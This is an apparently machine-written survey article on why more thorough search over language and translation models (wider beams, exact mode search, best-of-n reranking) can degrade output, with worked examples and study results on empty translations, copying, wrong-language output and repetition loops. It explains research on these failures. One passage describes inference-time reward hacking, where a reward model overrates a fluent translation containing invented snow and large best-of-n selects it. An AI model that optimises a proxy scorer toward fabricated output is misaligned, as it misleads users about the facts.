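# When searching harder over a learned model makes its outputs worse

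## What it means to search over a learned model

Searching over a learned model means scoring several candidate outputs and returning the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from the model that generates the outputs or from a second model trained to judge them. Past a certain point, a more thorough search often gives worse outputs. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search that always finds the text to which a translation model assigns the highest probability. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences, using a model that translated well with ordinary search methods. For about half of the sentences, the most probable German translation contained no words.

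### The probability of a whole text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given an input and the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities:

P(y₁ … y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁, x)

Here x is the input, for instance a sentence to translate, and the last token y_T is a special marker that ends the text. Every factor is below one, so each further token lowers the product. The probability of a forty-token translation is a product of forty-one factors, while that of an empty translation is a single factor, the probability that the end marker comes first.

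To sample a text, a program draws the first token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, uses the model to compute new probabilities, and repeats until it draws the end marker. Each text therefore appears with exactly the probability given by the product above. Searching for the mode, the single most probable text, is a different task, and sampling hardly ever produces the mode unless the text is very short. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives an example in which the most likely word has probability 0.45 at every step. Over seven steps, the sequence of most likely words has probability 0.45⁷, or about one draw in 270. Over a hundred steps, its probability is less than one in 10³⁴, although no other single sequence is more probable.

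The rest of the probability is spread over a huge number of individually less likely sequences, as a biased coin illustrates. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, as in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026), and is flipped a hundred times. All heads is the most probable sequence, about a hundred billion times likelier than any particular sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails. But there are about 3 × 10²⁵ such mixed sequences and only one of all heads, so in practice the flips always come out mixed. Information theorists call mixed sequences like these the typical set, and nearly all samples from a language model come from the model's equivalent of it.

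Real translation models behave like the coin. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models for six translation directions. On sentences held out from training, the distinct translations among the samples covered on average between 16.4 and 57.8 percent of the probability, depending on the direction. For some sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. Empty translations appeared for a minority of sentences and made up on average 1.2 of the 1,000 draws for those sentences, so a model's mode can be absurd even though sampling almost never produces it.

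### Greedy decoding, beam search and best-of-n

A small example shows how the common search procedures work. The task is to translate the German sentence "Heute fährt kein Zug nach Bern", which means that no trains are running to Bern today. To keep the arithmetic short, the imaginary model writes in two steps, first an opening word and then the rest of the sentence, and it has only three possible opening words: "Today" (probability 0.40), "There" (0.35) and "No" (0.25). All the numbers are invented. The last two columns give a separate judging model's score and the quality a careful bilingual reader would see, both from 0 to 10.

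| Candidate | Opening × rest | Probability | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today no train drives to Bern. | 0.40 × 0.30 | 0.12 | 5 | 5 |
| There is no train to Bern today. | 0.35 × 0.50 | 0.175 | 8 | 9 |
| No train. | 0.25 × 0.80 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Today snow has stopped every train to Bern. | 0.40 × 0.05 | 0.02 | 9 | 3 |

Many other texts share the remaining 0.485 of probability. None of them has more than 0.05, and each gets a 4 in both of the last columns.

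Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step and never goes back. Here it takes "Today", then the most likely continuation, and ends with the clumsy first candidate, which has probability 0.12. "Today" was the most likely opening word, but it led to a poor result. Stahlberg (2019) calls this weakness the garden-path problem in *Neural Machine Translation*.

Beam search reduces the risk by keeping several partial texts instead of one. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) describes it as a breadth-first search with pruning. At each step, the program extends every partial text it holds by every possible token, multiplies the probabilities, and keeps only the k most probable results, where k is the beam width. With k = 2, the program keeps "Today" and "There" and discards "No". After the second step, the two most probable texts are "There is no train to Bern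 today" at 0.175 and the clumsy version at 0.12. The program returns the first, which is a good translation.

With k = 3 the program also keeps "No". "No train." now has the highest probability, 0.20, and the user gets two words that leave out Bern and the day. Since the model has only three opening words, this search covers every possible output and finds the true mode. Greedy decoding is beam search with k = 1, so as k goes from 1 to 3, the translation's quality goes from 5 to 9 to 2, while its probability rises at every step.

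Real models have far more branches. Stahlberg notes that with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe. A beam of 10 or 100 therefore leaves nearly all of them unexamined. A wider beam also doesn't always find a more probable text than a narrow one, because a partial text that is more probable early on can displace one that would have ended up more probable.

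Best-of-n, also known as reranking, leaves the sampling alone and searches afterwards. As Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write out the procedure, a program draws n complete texts independently, scores each one, and returns the text with the highest score. The score generally comes from a reward model, which developers train on comparisons between outputs so that it predicts which ones people prefer. If the judging model in the example is such a reward model, the averages over many repetitions are these:

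| Samples drawn (n) | Average judge's score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 3.8 |

The harmful output here is the sentence about snow, which is fluent and specific, but the snow is made up. It has a 2 percent chance of appearing in any one draw, so with few samples it is usually absent and the program returns the good translation. With 100 samples it appears 87 percent of the time, and the program returns it whenever it appears. "No train.", the text that the widest beam search returned, does no harm here because this procedure maximises the reward model's score, which is only 2 for that text.

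### Scorer and quality, search error and model error

The scorer is whatever assigns the number. It can be the model's own probability, a reward model, a verifier that judges whether a solution is correct, or an automatic quality metric. True quality is what the users of the system want. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps between true quality and the scorer. A user has some measure of how acceptable an output is, but in practice nobody knows how to compute it. A reward function stands in for that measure, and a scoring function that a program can run stands in for the reward function.

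When the scorer is the model's own probability, the mismatch between the score and the intended goal is easy to see, because training fits the model to text and, as Aboulalaâ points out, no term in the training objective refers to whether a statement is true. The mismatch is subtler with reward models. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the score also rises on new examples, but it doesn't quite measure the intended goal.

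A scorer can be wrong without doing harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which the scorer overrates every output by the same constant. The outputs stay in the right order, so best-of-n selects exactly what a perfect judge would select. Adding three points to every score in the Bern example, for instance, would not change which output is selected. Errors matter when they change the order, especially near the top, because the search selects the highest-scoring output.

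Eikema and Aziz tested how much translations could improve if the best of a model's samples were chosen. For each sentence, they took 30 plain samples and had an "oracle" pick the one that scored highest on METEOR, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one. On held-out training data, single samples averaged 25.9 METEOR points, beam search 29.4 and the oracle's choices 34.8. The comparison favors the oracle, which saw the human translation and chose by the same metric used to grade it. Still, it shows that the samples often included a better translation than the one beam search found.

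A search error occurs when the search misses the output that the scorer rates highest. A model error occurs when the scorer rates a worse output above a better one. In the Bern example, the model makes a model error by giving "No train." the highest probability, and beam search with k = 2 makes a search error by missing it. The search error hides the model error, so the user gets a good translation. Stahlberg and Byrne found the same thing on a large scale. Beam search with a width of 10 missed the most probable translation for 57.7 percent of their sentences, and it never returned an empty one. Better search removes search errors, so it also removes any protection they gave against model errors.

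"Model error" does not always mean poor training, since a model that has learned its data perfectly can still have a bad mode. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine a sentence with 20 equally good translations, and a data set in which a fraction ε of the examples instead contain one of 10 worthless outputs. Each good translation then has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each worthless output has probability ε/10. Once ε exceeds one third, each worthless output is more probable than any good translation, and a perfect model has to reproduce that. With more good translations, the probability of each is lower, so less noise is needed. A long text has far more than 20 acceptable versions, so much less noise than a third can be enough.

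The problem should then mostly disappear in tasks that generally have one right answer, and in one such task it does. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) studied models that produce inflected forms of words, such as plurals and past tenses. The empty string was the most probable output only in extreme circumstances, such as when a model was trained on fewer than 100 examples.

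### Three outcomes of a larger search budget

The search budget is how many candidates a procedure considers, set by the beam width, the number of samples, or the depth of a tree of partial solutions. People often say that search "stops working" as the budget grows, but they can mean any of three outcomes. Each case in the following sections is an example of one of them.

In the simplest case, searching harder eventually lowers the true quality of the output. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, generate multiple answers to each school mathematics problem in the GSM8K test, and used a reward model to choose among them. As the number of samples grew, accuracy rose to a peak of 79.3 percent, then fell to 71.5 percent at 512 samples per problem. They attribute the drop to the reward model being reliable only on typical answers,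 since drawing more samples makes it more likely that an atypical one gets a mistakenly high score.

In other cases, quality levels off. Without the snow sentence in the Bern example, best-of-n settles on "There is no train to Bern today", and further samples use computing time but do no other harm. Any best-of-n curve must eventually flatten at the quality of the output that the scorer rates highest among those sampling can reach. Quality falls when the program returns something better before it reaches that output.

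Quality can also keep rising, but more slowly than it would without the scorer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a verifier guides the search for solutions to mathematics problems, and accuracy rises from 60 to 70 percent as the budget grows. Taking the most common answer from the same number of unguided samples would have raised accuracy from 50 to 75 percent. At the larger budget, the verifier makes accuracy lower than it would otherwise be, even though accuracy never falls as the budget grows. Researchers often plot coverage, the chance that at least one of the samples is correct, but a scorer that lags behind coverage isn't necessarily doing harm, because matching coverage would take a perfect judge, which no real system has.

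The three outcomes are easy to confuse because a graph of the scorer's number against true quality can look alarming in all of them. In the Bern example, the two averages agree at four samples and differ by a full point at 16, yet quality is higher at 16 than at the other three budgets shown. Wahi distinguishes disagreement between scorer and quality from a decline in quality. Khalaf and colleagues list four shapes that the quality curve can take: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a recovery, and a decline from the first step. Telling them apart requires a measure of quality that the search did not maximise, taken at several budgets. Recognising a scorer that only slows the gains requires a second run without that scorer.

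## Translation systems with wider beams and exact search

Researchers in machine translation were among the first to measure how a wider beam affects quality. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) ran systems that an Edinburgh team had built for a 2016 translation competition at many beam widths, for eight language pairs. Translations improved at first as the beam widened, then got worse in almost all cases. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Dividing each translation's score by its length (length normalization) moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases and raised the best quality reached for five of the eight pairs. Quality still fell beyond those widths, mainly because the translations became shorter.

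In the statistical systems that were standard before neural networks, Koehn and Knowles note, a wider beam typically gave better translations, though each increase helped less than the one before. These systems assembled a translation from a stored table of phrase pairs. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), who named the neural problem in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, put the usual beam widths for phrase-based systems at 100 to 500, while Google's neural system used 3 and Facebook's used 5. The older scorers also favored short translations, but their developers added a reward for each word, and the program finished only when it had covered the whole input. A neural system finishes whenever it produces the end marker, even if it hasn't translated everything.

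Most of this research dates from about 2017 to 2021 and concerns networks trained only to translate. The best translation systems today are large language models, and newer measurements of them show a different pattern.

The usual measure of quality in these studies is BLEU, which compares a system's output with a human translation, the reference. It combines four precisions: the shares of the output's single words and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. A brevity penalty then lowers the score of output that is too short:

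BLEU = bp × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), where bp = min(1, e^(1 − 1/r))

Here r is the length of the output divided by the length of the reference, and scores usually run from 0 to 100. Output at three quarters of the reference length loses 28 percent of its score to the penalty. The metric may therefore overstate how much wide beams harm translations for readers. Yang, Huang and Ma reply that a translation that short must have left something out, and they report the same decline with a different metric, METEOR.

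### Exact search

The decline could have been caused by a quirk of beam search, a problem that Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search avoids. Their program doesn't have to try every possible text, because a partial text is always more probable than any longer text that begins with it.

The program first runs an ordinary beam search and uses the probability of the result as a threshold. It then searches depth-first, extending one partial text as far as it can before trying the alternatives. Whenever a partial text falls below the threshold, the program drops it along with all its continuations, because extending a text can't raise its probability. When the program finds a complete text above the threshold, it raises the threshold to that text's probability.

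In the Bern example, beam search with k = 2 returns a translation with probability 0.175, which becomes the bar other translations must beat. "Today" starts at 0.40, but its best continuation reaches only 0.12, so the program drops all its continuations. "No" starts at 0.25 and leads to "No train." at 0.20, which raises the bar, and nothing else can beat it. If "No" had started at 0.15, the program could have skipped every text beginning with it. Stahlberg and Byrne's program also tries the end marker before any other token, which often raises the bar early, so a fairly probable empty translation makes the search faster.

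The full results of their English–German test compare exact search with the usual methods:

| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Going from greedy decoding to a beam of 10 removed some search errors and raised the translation score by one point. Exact search removed the remaining errors and lowered the score by 28 points. Ordinary translation programs never had a drop that large, because even a beam of 100, which is ten times slower than a beam of 10, still made search errors on 53.6 percent of sentences.

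The most probable translation was empty most often for long sentences, and almost always for source sentences of more than 40 tokens. Other network designs had the same problem, with 47.7 percent of translations empty for a recurrent network and 41.2 percent for a convolutional one. For a larger and better model of the same type as the original, 25.8 percent were still empty. Yoshida and colleagues later repeated the exact search on a Chinese–English system and found that 57.7 percent of its most probable translations were empty.

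When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty translations by requiring output longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the results were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. They then fixed the length exactly, using 48.3 percent of the test set to limit computing time. Beam search with a width of 10 scored 37.0. Exact search scored the same when restricted to translations as long as the beam's output, and 37.9 when restricted to the reference's length. Exact search therefore did no harm once the length was fixed, although a working system has no reference to take the length from. Yoshida and colleagues, who searched lengths of up to 12 tokens, likewise found that the most probable translation of a given length was nearly always fluent and relevant, provided that the length left room for a full sentence.

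Length normalization, the usual repair, prevented the collapse but did not make exact search better than beam search. On the same subset, exact search scored 27.2 without normalization and 36.4 with it, while a beam of 10 without normalization scored 37.0. The difference between the last two scores is small and comes from less than half of the test set. Still, if normalization had turned probability into a good scorer, exact search should have beaten a narrow beam that often misses the highest-scoring translation. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalization gets the length roughly right but leaves the underlying model error in place.

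### Why short translations score highest

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to each token of a good translation, including the end marker, and a probability of 0.002 to ending immediately, which gives an empty translation. A good translation of 20 tokens plus the end marker has probability 0.8²¹, or about 0.0092, so it is more probable than the empty one. At 30 tokens, the good translation has probability 0.8³¹, or about 0.00099, and the empty translation is twice as probable. Sampling would produce the empty translation only about once in 500 draws.

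The 0.8s in this example could all be correct. These models are locally normalized, so the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one at each step. Equally good wordings therefore have to split the probability, like the 20 equally good translations in the earlier example, and a long sentence has many places where this happens. For the longer sentence to remain more probable than an empty output, the probability of stopping immediately would have to shrink exponentially with the length of the source. Yoshida and colleagues measured that probability in their Chinese–English system and found only a moderate decline.

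A narrow beam usually hides the problem. At the first step, many opening words are more probable than the end marker, so a beam of 5 discards the empty translation before the scores of longer candidates fall below it. According to Yang, Huang and Ma, a wider beam makes the program encounter the end marker earlier, and the shorter finished candidates then score higher than the longer ones.

The training data can add to this bias. In *Multi-Sentence Resampling*, Provilkov and Malinin (2021) compared beams of 5 and 400 on a French–English test. For 90 percent of the sentences, the wider beam's translation was at least as good. For another 3 percent, it was only the beginning of the narrow beam's translation, as when "I can do this tomorrow if you wait" becomes "I can". These translations shrank from an average of 54 tokens to 9, and their BLEU fell from 38.7 to 0.1. They accounted for most of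 the overall loss, contributing about 1.2 points, while the remaining 7 percent of sentences contributed 0.4.

The damage started at about 30 tokens, and only 30 percent of the training sentences were longer than that. Provilkov and Malinin ran the same comparison on a speech recognition system, which also builds its text token by token but had learned from longer examples. In that system, the damage started at about 60 tokens. They then made longer training examples for the translation system by joining up to four randomly chosen sentences. On the French–English test, the retrained system did better with a beam of 800 than the original did at any width. The benefit was smaller on a larger English–German data set.

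### Changing the score and the stopping rule

Programs usually work with the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product over tokens into a sum. Length normalization divides that sum by the number of tokens. In the numerical example, the 30-token translation then scores the natural logarithm of 0.8, about −0.22, and the empty one scores the logarithm of 0.002, about −6.2, so the good translation scores much higher. Another method is to add a fixed reward for every word. Developers have to tune the size of the reward, and some versions stop adding it once the translation reaches its expected length.

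Yang, Huang and Ma trained a small network to predict that length from the source sentence. One of their scores combines the average log probability per token with BLEU's brevity penalty, using the predicted length instead of the reference length.

Changing the score also means changing the stopping rule. With plain probability, the program can stop as soon as the top text in the beam is complete, because unfinished texts can only lose probability as they grow. But an unfinished text's average log-probability per token can rise as it grows. Suppose the best finished text averages −0.30 per token, and the best unfinished one has a total of −12 so far. If texts can run to 50 tokens, the unfinished one could still reach −12/50, or −0.24, so the search has to continue. If the limit is 30 tokens, it can't do better than −0.40, so the program can stop.

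On a Chinese–English test, the uncorrected system scored 32.9 BLEU with a beam of 5. With beams of about 40, length normalization raised this to 34.3, the better stopping rule to 35.1, and scoring with predicted lengths to 36.2. Widening the beam now helped, since scoring with predicted lengths had reached only 35.8 with a beam of about 15. Part of the gain may come from the new scoring method's close resemblance to BLEU. But the translations also grew from 87 to 99 percent of the reference length, so they left out less of the source sentence.

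The effect of length normalization varies between systems. Provilkov and Malinin saw no decline in quality with it up to a beam width of 800, while Koehn and Knowles saw a decline beyond 50. Stahlberg and Byrne warn that such corrections often need retuning when the beam width changes.

### Copied sentences in the training data

Wider beams can also cause damage unrelated to length, by making a system copy the source sentence more often instead of translating it. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* that 1.1 to 2.0 percent of the supposed translations in two standard collections of training data were largely copies of the source. Beam search produced such copies more often than they occurred in the training data. For English to French, copies made up 2.6 percent of the output with a beam of 1, 2.9 percent with 5, 3.2 percent with 10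 and 3.5 percent with 20.

To measure the effect on quality, Ott and colleagues trained English–German models on data without copies and on versions of that data in which the source sentence replaced some of the translations. Copies in 1 percent of the examples lowered the score by 3.3 BLEU points with a beam of 20. With copies in 10 percent, scores fell by more than half at every beam width except 1 (greedy decoding). Without copies, quality improved as the beam widened.

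The copies score higher than good translations because only their first few words are improbable. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.01 to starting with the first word of the source, and 0.99 to each later step of the copy. A 30-token copy then has probability 0.01 × 0.99³⁰, or 0.0074, seven times that of the 30-token translation in the earlier example. The copy becomes more probable than the translation only at the 22nd token, and a narrow beam will usually have discarded it well before then. Length normalization doesn't help, since the copy is as long as the good translation and has a higher average score per token. Ott and colleagues found that in a real English–French model, the next word of a copy became almost certain after three tokens.

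Ott and colleagues reduced the damage with two simple measures. They filtered out training pairs that a model trained on cleaner data scored poorly, and they discarded finished candidates that shared at least half of their words with the source. Together, these measures gained 0.5 BLEU points over the original system. Yang, Huang and Ma object that copying occurs only in European-language data sets, while their Chinese–English system also got worse with wider beams. Copying therefore can't explain the whole decline, and Ott and colleagues claim only that it explains part of it.

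They also saw quality decline without beam search. As they increased the number of samples per sentence to as many as 10,000 and selected the most probable one, the probability of the selected translation kept rising, but its BLEU score eventually fell. This suggests that the scorer causes the decline.

### Translations in the wrong language

Systems that handle many languages can fail in a related way. Yang, Lee and Tadepalli (2024), in *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested a single model on pairs of languages that it had never seen together in training. Some of its output was in the wrong language, and wider beams made this more common:

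| Beam width | German–French: BLEU | German–French: wrong language | Czech–German: BLEU | Czech–German: wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.3 | 23.1% | 15.4 | 12.3% |
| 10 | 16.1 | 31.7% | 15.0 | 17.4% |
| 20 | 14.3 | 41.4% | 14.2 | 22.0% |

Almost all of the wrong-language output was in English or the source language, and the source-language output was mostly a copy of the source sentence. Yang, Lee and Tadepalli traced the translation of one French sentence into German. With a beam of 5, the English candidates dropped out after the third step. With a beam of 20, they stayed in and ranked first by the seventh step. The first English word had a probability of only about 3 percent, but each later English word was likely given the words before it. The finished English sentence was more probable than the German one, so the narrow beam produced German only because of a search error.

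Their remedy was to add a second scorer, a small language-identification program that estimates at each step how likely each candidate is to be in the requested language. This estimate counts toward the candidate's score. For German to French, wrong-language output fell from 23.1 to 1.4 percent and BLEU rose from 17.3 to 20.7, without retraining the translation model.

### Translation by large language models

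Newer tests of systems built on large language models show little of the earlier decline in quality at commonly used beam widths. *Salute the Classic* (2024) revisited the problems Koehn and Knowles listed, using a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to translate German into English. Wider beams raised the model's BLEU score and hardly changed its score on COMET, a learned metric that is more sensitive to meaning. The paper suggests that the beam search problem may not apply to such models. In *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025), which tested two other language models, a beam of 5 consistently gave better translations than sampling but was slower.

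In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) used NLLB-200, a large model made only for translation, to translate from English into 124 languages with beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. About half of the languages benefited from a width of 7. They went no wider because of the earlier findings, so their results don't show whether quality would fall at 50 or 100. In *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* (2026), BLEU improved little beyond a width of 4, while the running time kept growing almost in proportion to the width.

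A wider beam fixed truncated outputs in one recent system, although wide beams had caused this kind of fault in earlier ones. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) describes a translator for Nawatl, an indigenous language of Mexico, that cut some single words off in the middle. This was a search error, because the narrow beam ended on a probable fragment and lost the complete word, which would have scored higher. Widening the beam from 4 to 8 removed every such case from the set of test words. The test did not cover long sentences or much wider beams.

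The wrong-language problem also appears in at least one general-purpose model. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) tested Cohere's Command R on prompts that called for an answer in a different language. For languages outside the Indo-European family, the share of answers that passed a line-by-line language check fell from 73.9 percent with greedy decoding to 65.6 percent with a beam of 10. These were general prompts rather than translation tasks, but the decline resembles the one in the multilingual translation systems.

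*Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) describes the link between a translation's probability and its quality as weak. The paper trained models to make the probabilities of their translations correlate more closely with estimated quality. Searching for the most probable translation then worked better, even with Tower, a family of language models already specialised for translation.

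## The most probable text from language models

Continuing a news story or answering an open question allows many more acceptable outputs than translation, which has to match a source sentence. Searching for the most probable output also fails in more ways on these tasks.

### Beam search on open-ended text

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model, write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web page. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

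| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.1 | 0.4% |

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to each token. Human text, with a perplexity of 12.4, averages about 8 percent per token, while the beam search text averages about 67 percent. Beam search succeeded in finding text that the model rates far above human writing, so the fault lies in the model's scoring.

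Given a made-up news item about English-speaking unicorns, beam search with a width of 32 produced a sentence about a scientific study and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Another beam search continuation repeated, word for word, a stock phrase about giving an overview of the state of the art in computer vision. Wider beams looped less by this measure, but Holtzman and colleagues attribute this largely to shorter passages. With beams of 64 or more, GPT-2 Large and a version twice its size stopped right after the unicorn prompt, much as the translation models produced empty outputs.

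Plain sampling avoided the loops but often became incoherent, and one passage about stranded whales included the invented word "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues blame the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens at each step. Each has a tiny probability, but together they come up too often. Their remedy, nucleus or top-p sampling, samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share p, here 0.95. The resulting text came close to human text on both measures.

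### The likelihood trap

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured the quality of text between the extremes of probability. They gave GPT-2 Large the first 20 words of news articles and had it write 30-token continuations. They then picked 100 continuations with widely varying probabilities, and 146 crowdworkers rated them as "Terrible", "Bad", "Passable", "Decent" or "High Quality".

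Average quality rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58, then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this decline the likelihood trap. Over 30 tokens, the turning point corresponds to an average probability of about 14 percent per token. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, a continuation beyond that point, at −14, mostly repeated the prompt, while one at −74, or about 8 percent per token, was a sensible sentence about the team. A much less probable continuation of a different prompt, at −229, was gibberish.

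Less than 0.5 percent of the model's probability lies on text above the turning point. Sampling therefore rarely produces such text, but a search for the most probable text favors it.

The position of the turning point is uncertain because each point on the curve averages only five continuations and the raters agreed only weakly. The position also seems to depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues built a sampler that favored probable continuations but discarded everything above −58, and it did worse than the ordinary methods. The cutoff removed almost nothing for some prompts and nearly half of the samples for others.

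Total probability also didn't fully predict which texts raters preferred. Developers often adjust sampling with a temperature, which raises every next-token probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. Temperatures below 1 favor likely tokens, and at 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. When Zhang and colleagues paired continuations sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with plain samples of the same total probability, the raters clearly preferred the low-temperature ones.

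### How a repetition loop feeds itself

Holtzman and colleagues repeated a phrase many times in GPT-2's input and found that its probability rose with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. The usual explanation is induction heads, network components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Each repetition gives these heads another occurrence to copy from.

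In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) extended the measurement to eleven open models and up to 200 repetitions. By the last repetition, the typical chance that the next token would break the loop was about one in 400 for Llama-3.2-3B and less than one in 60 million for Gemma-2-9B.

The probability of one more repetition is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a 0.9 probability of continuing the loop, the whole sentence repeats with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, and sampling soon leaves the loop. At 0.999 per token, the probability that the sentence repeats is 99 percent. Greedy decoding never leaves the loop once every token in it is the most likely one at its step, even if each has a probability of only 0.6. Top-p sampling can also get stuck, because with p at 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more becomes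 the only candidate. Chen and Wang found that under top-p sampling, between 71 and 100 percent of their test phrases, depending on the model, had no alternative token available during the last ten repetitions. Under plain sampling, every phrase still had one.

The same arithmetic explains why a search for probable text finds loops. If each token in a loop has a probability of 0.99, a hundred of them multiply the text's probability by about 0.37, while a hundred tokens of ordinary prose at 0.08 each multiply it by about 10⁻¹¹⁰. A long enough loop is therefore more probable than ordinary prose of the same length, however improbable its start, just as copied sentences in translation make up for their improbable first words.

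### Loops in recent chat and reasoning models

Looping became less severe as chat models improved, but it has returned in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-gram (a sequence of 30 units of text) appeared at least 20 times.

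Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76 percent of its answers, and a 32-billion-parameter one looped in 37 percent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent, while QwQ-32B, whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4 percent. Raising the temperature largely removed the loops. The ordinary chat versions of Qwen and Phi-4 mostly looped very little, although a few small ones did loop.

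Pipis and colleagues explain the loops with a model that has learned the easy steps of an argument better than the hard ones. Suppose that at some point, 70 percent of the training examples continue with the right next step and 30 percent restate an earlier fact. A weak model that can't distinguish the right step from four other candidates splits the 70 percent evenly, giving each of the five a probability of 14 percent. Restating the fact is now the most likely single action, so greedy decoding selects it, returns to the same point and selects it again.

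Pipis and colleagues reproduced this effect in a small network trained to solve a puzzle with five branches. Greedy decoding reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of cases, although picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20 percent. In a version whose training examples also explored wrong branches, sampling at a temperature of 1 succeeded in 72 percent of cases, but it needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. They therefore call temperature a stopgap, because it gets the model out of loops without correcting the probabilities that caused them.

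Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built 700 tasks that tend to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The table gives the share of answers in which open models got stuck repeating sentences:

| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4% | 44.9% | 3.9% |
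| Phi-4-reasoning | 33.4% | 13.4% | 9.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 17.6% | 8.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat) | 7.4% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

On AIME problems, the open models looped in up to 20 percent of answers at a temperature of 0.1 and up to 7 percent at 1.0. The models ran with a mild penalty on repeated tokens, so these rates might be higher without it.

Loops of digits were common even in chat models and did not always become rarer at higher temperatures. For Phi-4-reasoning, they rose from 20 percent of answers at a temperature of 0.1 to 39 percent at 1.0. Some of these may be false positives, because Duan and colleagues count any repeating run of digits longer than 500 tokens as a loop. One sample task asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros.

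Commercial models looped on 5 to 23 percent of the same tasks, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro near the bottom of that range. These models looped on almost none of the AIME problems. Duan and colleagues ran them only at their default settings, so the results don't show how often they would loop under greedy decoding. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Chat models also loop when they write lists, tables and data files. Chen and Wang found that at a temperature of 0.6, with no tokens excluded from sampling, 53 of 360 such outputs from Qwen3-4B and 40 of 360 from Llama-3.1-8B looped until they reached the length limit. At a temperature of 1, the counts fell to 24 and 0. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), model providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid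 loops.

Penalties on repetition also help, but they can reduce accuracy. One widely used penalty, DRY, lowers a token's score more when the token would extend a longer repeat of earlier text. Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on mathematics tests, where a derivation has to reuse the same expressions. They replaced it with a penalty that depends on how many times the same continuation has already occurred. This kept the original accuracy, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

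### Exact modes of LLaMA models

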